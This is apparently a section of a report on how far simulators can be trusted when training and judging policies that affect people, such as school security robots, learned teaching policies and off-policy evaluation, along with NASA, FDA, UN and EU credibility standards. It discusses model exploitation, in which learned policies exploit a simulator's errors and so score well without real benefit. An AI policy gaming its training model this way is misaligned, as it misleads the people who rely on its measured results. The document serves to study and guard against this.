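| C | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Simulator 2 has much smaller errors, averaging 0.8 people compared with 5 for Simulator 1. But it rates policy B above policy A, although B would protect two fewer people. Simulator 1 overrates every policy by the same amount, so it ranks them correctly, but it would still mislead a school about whether the robots were worth buying.

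Fidelity checks can miss a wrong ranking because they mostly cover behaviour under the old policy. Simulators with the same test score can also disagree. *EVOL* (2026), a paper on choosing the order in which students study topics, trained five versions of one student model on different samples of the same data. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, each version rated the correct one as more likely about 70 per cent of the time. But when the versions ranked topics by how well a student had mastered them, their rank correlation with the original version was only 0.62. Teaching policies built with the original version did worse when another version simulated the student.

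### The robust evaluation matrix

Education has the longest record of testing such policies on people. Since the 1960s, researchers have fitted models of how students learn, used them to choose the next exercise, and tried the resulting policies with real students.

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill collected records from more than 1,000 pupils who used a program that teaches fractions. They used models of these pupils to design new teaching policies, then compared five policies in an experiment with more than 300 pupils. The new policies had done better in simulation, but the pupils' test scores did not differ significantly. This result led to a better way of testing policies in advance.

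One probable reason is that the simulations gave every pupil 40 exercises. In the experiment, pupils under the ordinary policy completed about 48, because it used a quick type of exercise, while pupils under the other policies averaged 28 or fewer.

A more general problem, model exploitation, is hard to notice when researchers use the same student model to design a policy and to score it. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, therefore proposed scoring each policy under several student models, including some not used to design it. The results go in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. The scores in this example are out of 16.

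| Policy (invented example) | Student model A | Student model B | Student model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed with model A | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Designed with model B | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary teaching | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Model A predicts three extra points from the first policy, but the other two models predict that it will do no better than ordinary teaching, or worse. The second policy's predicted gain is smaller but positive under all three models, so it is the safer one to try.

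The three researchers used the matrix to choose a policy for their next experiment. The policy gave the quickest exercises first and skipped those that covered only skills the pupil had probably mastered. The models predicted an improvement of 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least one point. In the trial of 220 pupils, those under the new policy averaged 7.97 and those under the ordinary one averaged 8.12. Pupils under the new policy had improved slightly more since their first test, but the difference was not significant.

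The models represented learning differently, but all of them used earlier records to estimate how long an exercise would take. In those records, pupils had usually reached the quick exercises after a lot of practice. When those exercises came first, pupils took much longer over them. The pupils also differed from those in the earlier data. A matrix of models protects against a wrong assumption only if at least one of the models does not make it.

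### What separated successes from failures

In 2019 the same three researchers reviewed experiments that had compared learned teaching policies with other policies on real students. According to *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D’Eramo and Lugrin, 2025), the main result was that at least one learned policy significantly outperformed every alternative in 21 of 36 studies. The total is uncertain because the review mentions both 36 and 41 studies and its categories add up to 40, so the share is between 51 and 58 per cent.

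How well learned policies worked depended heavily on the task. They beat every alternative in 11 of 14 studies of vocabulary and similar material, for which psychologists have good models of memory and forgetting. No study clearly succeeded in ordering topics that build on one another, such as those in fractions. In classrooms, only 3 of 15 studies found a significant advantage, and another 4 found one only for weaker students.

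The choice of comparison also mattered. Of the 24 studies that found an advantage for at least some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. About a third of the remaining studies used such weak comparisons. Some successful teams also tested their policies under several models beforehand, while several unsuccessful teams relied on a single model that turned out to be too optimistic.

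Good theory may not be the only reason the vocabulary studies succeeded. They often took place in laboratories, with material that was new to everyone, and these counts can't separate the causes. Still, the school robots have more in common with the difficult cases, since no established theory predicts how an attacker responds to a robot.

The measured benefit of a learned policy can depend on what it is compared with. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, a more recent experiment with more than 1,000 learners, a learned schedule produced larger gains than a fixed course and used fewer activities. Learners who chose their own activities gained about as much as those with the learned schedule, but they needed more activities and more of them dropped out.

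Many researchers still don't test their policies on people. Riedmann and colleagues cite a newer review of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education, 37 of which relied on simulated data or existing records. In *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Azhar, Segal and Gal trained and evaluated their policies entirely on public records from tens of thousands of students.

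### Tests that need no new participants

The easiest test is to run the policy in several independently built simulators. *EVOL* changed only the training sample and the random starting point, so its five student models still had the same design. A stricter test would be to have a second team build a simulator from the same recordings without seeing the first team's. For the school robots, even a few alternative response models would help. Testing six strategies against four response models, with 600 attacks for each combination, would require 14,400 attacks and take eight hours at two seconds each.

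Off-policy evaluation, which the records from micro-randomised trials also allow, needs no simulator. It reuses recorded decisions, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. Let $\mu(a|x)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a|x)$ the probability under the new policy. With $n$ recorded decisions and rewards $r_i$, the estimate is

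$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\, r_i$$

Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that this is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

Suppose a tutoring program responds to a mistake with a hint 80 per cent of the time and the full solution 20 per cent of the time. The new policy would reverse these percentages.

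| Response (invented example) | Times recorded | Next answer correct | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 80 | 40 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Solution | 20 | 14 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |

Under the old policy, 54 per cent of the next answers were correct. The estimate for the new one is $(40 \times 0.25 + 14 \times 4)/100 = 66$ per cent. But 56 of those 66 points come from the 20 occasions when the program gave a solution. If two more of those students had answered correctly, the estimate would have risen by eight points. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 100 records are equivalent to about 31 decisions made under the new policy.

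The problem grows quickly when a policy makes several decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. After ten decisions, a single session can have a weight of more than a million. With the probabilities in this example, about 130,000 recorded sessions would provide only as much information as one session run under the new policy. The method is therefore most useful for single decisions, short sequences, or policies that resemble the old one.

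The records must also contain enough variety. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes a teaching system that chose from a narrow range of difficulty levels regardless of the student's ability. Policies learned from its records stayed close to the existing policy because the records contained little evidence about alternatives. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* that patients and students differ, so the policy with the best average result may be wrong for the next person, about whom there are no records yet.

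Off-policy evaluation has nevertheless been used successfully to choose a policy. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used it to select a policy for Refraction, a game about fractions, and then tested the best policies on 2,000 students. The learned policy improved the reward by 32 per cent and did significantly better than a random order and one designed by experts. However, the reward measured progress through the game, so the students did not necessarily learn more about fractions.

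The existing recordings from the school experiment are unsuitable for this method. Each robot kept to one approach for the whole session, so $\mu$ is zero for most of the moves the learned policy would make.

### Searching for failures

An average over random simulations can hide rare disasters. If a policy fails badly in one attack in 1,000, a test of 600 random attacks has a 55 per cent chance of missing the failure. A *failure search* instead looks for the conditions in which the policy does worst. It varies conditions such as the attacker's starting point, his speed and the delay in the camera signal, keeps the combinations that produce the most victims, and varies those further. Such a search should find cases like the late pilot response that brought two simulated aircraft close to collision in Stroeve's work.

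This field is fairly young. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed describe their survey, *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, as the first literature review on the subject. It covers 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. They attribute the difficulty of testing to the huge number of possible situations and to behaviour that varies between runs.

A failure search needs limits on what it may vary. Without them, it will find unrealistic failures, such as robots failing against an attacker who runs at 100 kilometres an hour. It should also report how likely each failure is, because a disaster that needs five unlikely events matters less than one that needs only a closed door. Some failures will come from errors in the simulator, so the most serious failures are worth re-enacting with human participants. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the search can't test human reactions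 that are missing from the simulator.

### Comparing simulated and real rankings

If people have already experienced several policies, developers can directly measure whether a simulator ranks those policies correctly. They use the simulator to predict each policy's result without data from that policy, then compare the predicted order with the real one. *Q-OIL* did something similar with six methods for training robots, and the studies of simulated chatbot users did so with nine assistants.

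Such a comparison shows less when it covers few policies. A random ranking would put three policies in the right order one time in six, but five policies only one time in 120. A rank correlation also treats all swaps between neighbours alike. With five policies, it is 0.9 whether the simulator swaps the best two or the worst two, although only the first mistake changes which policy the developer picks. It is therefore worth reporting how much worse the policy the simulator ranks first is than the policy that was really best.

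McClurg and Wagner could try this with their existing data, because the virtual-reality experiment had five conditions, including one without a robot. They would first need to give the siren, the smoke and the robot's approach separate terms in the response model, which currently hardly distinguishes some of the conditions. The real order of the conditions is also uncertain, because with groups of 30, two conditions that truly differ by three victims will appear in the wrong order about one time in five.

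In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), researchers fitted simulated users to records from an old policy, then used 200,000 of these users to forecast how people would respond to a new one. According to the paper, such forecasts carry no guarantee but should be useful if the records contain varied behaviour and the new policy is not radically different from the old. Sending both school robots to one floor does not meet the second condition.

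### Trials with people

Collecting expert opinions takes fewer resources than running a trial that measures outcomes. In *StudentSim* (2026), competitive chess players rated replies from chess tutors, some of which had trained with a simulated student, without knowing which system had written them. Such ratings are independent of the training reward, but they don't measure whether anyone's chess improved, which the paper leaves to a later study.

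Riedmann and colleagues measured an outcome in a five-week trial that randomly assigned 56 German primary-school children to one of two versions of a reading app. When a child made a mistake, a cartoon owl gave encouragement, a hint or the solution. A fixed rule written by experts chose the response in one version, and a learned policy chose it in the other. The policy had been trained on records from 144 children and kept learning during the trial.

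| | Reading percentile before | Reading percentile after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 38.2 | 52.8 | 14.6 |
| Experts' rule | 33.5 | 51.2 | 17.7 |

Both groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about 6 percentile points in favour of the learned policy to about 12 in favour of the experts' rule. The learned policy's average reward was 42 per cent higher than in its training on the earlier records, so a developer who watched only the reward would have expected a clear success.

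*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that differences between teaching policies are usually small because students learn a good deal under any reasonable one. Detecting these differences takes a large trial. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in ten Taipei high schools during a five-month programming course. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot tutor. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise for half of them, and the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

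The algorithm has a small simulator of each student with three quantities: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. It updates its estimates of these from the student's attempts and conversations with the chatbot. It then simulates many sequences of exercises, chooses the one with the best predicted result, assigns the first exercise in that sequence, and repeats. The team had calibrated the model in a pilot study the previous summer.

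In a final exam without computers, the personalised group scored 0.156 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.30. This is good evidence that a policy based on a simple model of people can beat a sensible alternative. But a trial with 770 students, the number analysed here, would detect a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations only slightly more than half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 700 students in each group.

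Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained only 0.008. The difference has a margin of error of about 0.27, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the better policy depends on who receives it, and a ranking based on the average student would not show this.

### Shadow operation and staged release

In *shadow operation*, the policy receives live data and records what it would do, but nobody carries out its decisions. School robots could do this during ordinary days and evacuation drills. The records would show late camera signals, lost tracking and false alarms without exposing anyone to a siren or smoke, but they couldn't show how people would react to the robots.

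Shadow operation also takes a long time to establish that an error is rare. If a school has no false alarm in 300 days, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 days. If a hundred schools each ran the system for 180 days without a false alarm, the upper limit would fall to about one in 6,000 days.

A *staged release* then gives the policy real control in a few places and expands only if the results stay within limits set in advance. The first school might let the robots track a person but require a member of staff to give permission before they release smoke. Developers should write down the conditions for stopping before the release begins, because afterwards it is tempting to explain each problem away.

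During use, operators need to monitor whether the policy's inputs and people's responses still resemble those in the simulator. They also need a *fallback rule*, a behaviour that takes over when the policy can't be trusted. For example, a robot could stop and alert an operator if its camera signal is more than a few seconds old. The fallback should be simple enough for engineers to test in every situation that can trigger it, and it should not depend on the part that has failed.

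*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reviews the algorithm in the tooth-brushing app Oralytics after a real deployment, including whether its fallback methods were worthwhile. The team also fitted a new model to each of the 72 participants with usable data and simulated the trial again. They did this to compare the algorithm with one that pooled less data, and to check whether apparent signs of learning could have arisen by chance.

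This kind of monitoring works for an app that makes decisions every day. School robots might be in place for decades before an attack, so a staged release could measure their faults and side effects but not how many lives they save. The only advance evidence from humans about lives saved comes from virtual reality.

### How many participants the school robots would need

To compare two policies, researchers need enough participants to distinguish the difference in averages from ordinary variation between people. Suppose the averages differ by $\delta$ and the groups have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

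$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

people. In the recorded sessions, the number of victims had a standard deviation of 15.5 without robots and 13.7 with them. The first row below uses the averages from those sessions (33.0 and 21.8 victims), and the others use the simulator's predictions.

| Comparison | Difference in victims | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Robots or no robots | 11.2 | 27 |
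| Learned policy or robots that stay at their starting positions | 6.65 | 67 |
| Learned policy or the rule of pursuing the attacker across floors | 1.76 | 950 |

The number in the last row is so large because it depends on the square of the difference. Roughly 400 per group would be enough if people varied as little as the simulated attackers, with a standard deviation of about 9, but people in the experiment varied more. McClurg's team took about three months to obtain 150 usable sessions, so 1,900 would take more than three years. If each person tried both policies, as in the repeated-session design described earlier, about 480 people in total would be enough.

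A trial could realistically compare three groups of 30: one without robots, one with the learned policy and one with the rule of pursuing the attacker across floors. If the learned policy works as well as predicted, the trial has a nearly nine in ten chance of showing that it is better than no robots. If the true benefit is half as large, the chance falls to about one in three, so a non-significant result would not prove that the policy is useless.

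The same trial could not reliably show whether the learned policy or the rule is better. Even if their averages came out exactly as predicted, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 victims in favour of the learned policy to 9 in favour of the rule. The trial could still reveal a very large difference, or a weakness that participants discover and exploit. If it revealed neither, the remaining grounds for choosing favour the rule, which scores better in simulation and is easier for a school to understand and check.

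## What standards and regulators require of a simulator

Aerospace engineers and makers of medical devices often use simulators to support safety decisions, so both fields have standards for judging when a simulator can be trusted for this. Regulators of automated driving have recently added their own. A developer of a school robot could follow most of the steps in these rules, although none of them were written for that purpose.

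In a handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) defines *verification* as determining how far a simulator complies with its specifications, and *validation* as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. In the school simulator, verification would check whether the program calculates the robots' influence according to the formula. Validation would check whether people respond to robots as the formula predicts. A program that correctly calculates a wrong formula would pass verification but fail validation. *Credibility* is the trust in the simulator's results that is justified by verification, validation and other evidence.

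The standards require more evidence when a decision rests mainly on the simulator, and when a mistake could do more harm.

### The steps for medical devices

The medical version of this principle is V&V 40, the usual name for *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The 2018 edition is still current. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends V&V 40 in its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A commentary with the same title as the guidance (Lenz, 2022) quotes the FDA's complaint that manufacturers' submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting a model in its particular use.

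Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, counts nine steps in the draft of this guidance. The main steps are easiest to follow through the worked example in ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), which is about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shinbone.

The manufacturer begins with the *question of interest*, the question that the decision depends on. In this example, the question is which tray size would do worst in a fatigue test, where a machine loads the tray repeatedly to see whether it breaks. The *context of use* is the simulator's specific role and scope in answering that question, and its description also covers any other evidence the manufacturer will use. Here the simulator only picks the size, and a real tray of that size still has to survive the test.

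The next step is to assess the *model risk*, which combines the simulator's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A wrong choice of size could let a weak tray reach patients, some of whom would need another operation. The risk would be higher if the simulation replaced the physical test.

Before collecting the evidence, the manufacturer then sets *credibility goals* for how rigorously it will check the program's calculations, the inputs, and the match between simulated and measured results. It must also consider whether the conditions of the validation tests resemble those of the intended use. If the evidence falls short of the goals, the manufacturer can collect more, improve the model, or give the simulator a smaller role in the decision.

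V&V 40 covers only physics-based models. The FDA's guidance extends to mechanistic models and others built from first principles, but MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it excludes standalone machine-learning models. This scope includes the glucose equations in a diabetes simulator, but not a patient's decision to follow advice or a neural network that predicts where an attacker will walk.

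### NASA's matrix

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has a much wider scope, covering every type of model, including statistical ones. NASA developed the original version in response to investigations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version contains 43 requirements and is binding only when a NASA directive or contract cites it. A matrix helps managers decide how strictly to follow it.

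| Simulator's influence on the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: the only evidence | – | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4: the main evidence | – | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: balanced with other evidence | – | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: limited support | – | – | – | Discretion | Discretion |
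| 1: minimal support | – | – | – | – | Discretion |

The label "full" marks clear candidates for meeting every requirement, while "discretion" leaves the choice to managers and a technical authority. For people, minor harm is an injury that needs first aid, and catastrophic harm is permanent disability or death.

NASA also grades a simulator from 0 to 4 on each of five factors: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of its development. It advises against combining the grades, so excellent programming can't make up for weak validation. For validation, a grade of 2 requires the key outputs to agree with data from a "sufficiently similar" system. A grade of 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and a grade of 4 requires it over the system's full range of operation.

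The school simulator could reach level 2 at best, and only if volunteers in virtual reality count as similar enough to attackers. The routes of five real attackers don't raise it to level 3, because they test only one output.

NASA also expects reports to include a warning when a simulation has been used beyond its validated limits. The 43.6 per cent reduction in victims predicted for robots that change floors would need such a warning.

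### Virtual tests of automated driving

The newest rules concern automated vehicles, whose simulators usually include other road users. UN News (2026) reports that the first global rules on automated driving require audited safety management and virtual testing tools that meet strict credibility criteria. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 as UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN rules are not yet in force, but an official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to take effect in January 2027.

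Manufacturers must combine virtual tests with track and road tests, make a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and keep monitoring it after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed in June, that would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

Regulators have not yet agreed on every detail of how to judge virtual tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 workshop on extending these tests to other vehicle rules, lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open points.

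The European Union has had its own credibility assessment since 2022. It covers what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules but left this assessment unchanged. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, so that authorities can approve unlimited numbers of each type instead of 1,500 a year. In one of the new tests, an object crosses the car's path to create a high risk of collision. The object stands in for a pedestrian, so the test does not measure how real pedestrians react to a car without a driver.

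### Two uses of the school simulator

Applied to the school robots, these steps give very different results for two possible uses of the same simulator.

| Step | Choosing conditions for the next virtual-reality study | Justifying robots in real schools |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which strategies should new volunteers face? | Would the robots prevent more harm than they cause? |
| Context of use | Rank strategies in one virtual school | Predict the effects on attackers, pupils and rescuers in many schools |
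| Influence | High, but new recordings will soon correct a mistake | High, with no record of any real attack where robots were present |
| Possible harm from an error | Wasted sessions and discomfort for volunteers | Deaths |
| NASA's matrix | Discretion | Full |
| Credibility goal | Large differences between strategies hold under several response models | The benefit and side effects are known within margins fixed in advance |

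The existing fidelity tests are nearly enough for choosing the next study. The main addition would be to compare strategies under several response models, as suggested earlier. The study should then include any strategies whose ranking depends on the model.

Justifying deployment would require much more evidence. Volunteers, including some trying to defeat the learned policy, would have to face it in several school layouts. Engineers would have to test real robots with imperfect cameras and real smoke, and police would have to practise alongside the robots. Even then, the decision would remain in the "full" part of the matrix, because the simulator's influence falls to level 2 only with data from the real system in its real environment, which here means data from a real attack.

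McClurg plans to make the virtual environment more realistic "rather than attempting unsafe real-world validation". That is right for the attack itself, but navigation, false alarms and smoke can be tested in an empty school without the same danger, and virtual reality is a poor substitute for those tests.

### Where the frameworks fall short

| Framework | Simulated human behaviour | Policy trained in the simulator |
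|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 | Outside its scope | No specific requirement |
| FDA guidance | Bodily processes, but not choices learned from data | No specific requirement |
| NASA standard and handbook | Within scope, but without specific tests | General advice on AI models |
| UN and EU driving rules | Included when a manufacturer simulates other road users | Tests of the finished vehicle on track and road |

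A manufacturer normally designs a knee implant before simulating it, so the design has no special tendency to suit the model's errors. A policy trained in a simulator does have this tendency, and it may reach situations that validation before training did not cover. A developer could record which situations the finished policy reaches, compare them with the validated ones, and collect new data where they differ. Each round of retraining would require another comparison.

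The NASA handbook comes closest to dealing with this problem. It recommends testing AI models on data independent of the training data, including unusual conditions, and checking whether a model has learned coincidental patterns. These checks would help find faults in the school simulator's movement model, but they would reveal that the robots' policy relies on an untested formula only if someone also examined what the policy does.

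The driving rules partly avoid the problem by requiring tests of the finished vehicle outside the simulator, much as aviation regulators compared the finished ACAS Xa with TCAS. Monitoring after release can also detect changes in how people behave around the vehicles. Neither approach would reveal much about school robots, because attacks are so rare.

### Review boards and misuse

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally supported research on people. McClurg and Wagner had this approval, and their studies counted as *minimal risk*, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily experience in daily life or routine examinations. The researchers told volunteers what the task involved, watched for distress and let them stop.

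This approval covers the volunteers but not the pupils who might later share a building with the robots. Under federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-term effects of applying the research among its risks. A school therefore can't treat the board's approval as evidence that the robots are safe to use.

A simulator that predicts the number of victims could also help someone plan an attack. McClurg and Wagner limit the release of their data and code for this reason, although they have published the general modelling framework, including the code for training the movement model. Withholding the rest makes misuse harder, but also makes mistakes harder for others to find. NASA's two highest grades for technical review require independent reviewers. One compromise would be to give vetted reviewers confidential access and publish their findings.

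The simulator also leaves out harm on days without an attack, because every simulated episode contains an attacker. Over a given period, the net benefit of the robots is roughly

$$aB - fh$$

where $a$ is the number of attacks, $B$ the number of victims prevented in each, $f$ the number of false activations, and $h$ the average number of people hurt in each of those. The simulator estimates only $B$.

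Suppose 1,000 schools have robots, each school has one false activation every ten years, and there is an attack at one of them every 20 years. There would be 2,000 false activations for each attack. If one in 200 seriously injured somebody, perhaps in a rush for the stairs, there would be ten injuries per attack. In the virtual-reality sessions, robots with smoke reduced the number of victims by about 11. A fall is usually less serious than a gunshot wound, but injuries from false activations could still offset much of the benefit.

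Robots could also obstruct rescuers. The policy rewards them for staying close to the attacker, which is where police need to go, and their smoke would make it harder for officers to tell an attacker from a fleeing student. The simulation contains no police or medics, so training can't teach the robots to move aside for them. Developers would need to handle this separately, for example with a control that lets police stop the robots and the smoke immediately.

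### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
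| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as biometrics, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A security robot would not be high-risk just because it works in a school, since the education category covers uses such as admissions and exams. If its cameras identified people by their faces, the rules on biometrics could apply.

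The amended law defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Stopping an attacker fits this definition. A cleaning robot's emergency mode would probably count as a safety function, but its cleaning would not. However, a mobile robot is also machinery, which the same amendment removed from the products directly subject to the full high-risk rules. Equivalent duties will come through further machinery legislation, which will determine when they apply to school robots.

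Where the full duties apply, training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for, which would be hard to show if adult volunteers stood in for teenage attackers. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system's own output distorts its later data. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would not apply to the school simulator while it remains a research tool. The exemption would not cover a robot that a company developed with the simulator for sale in Europe.
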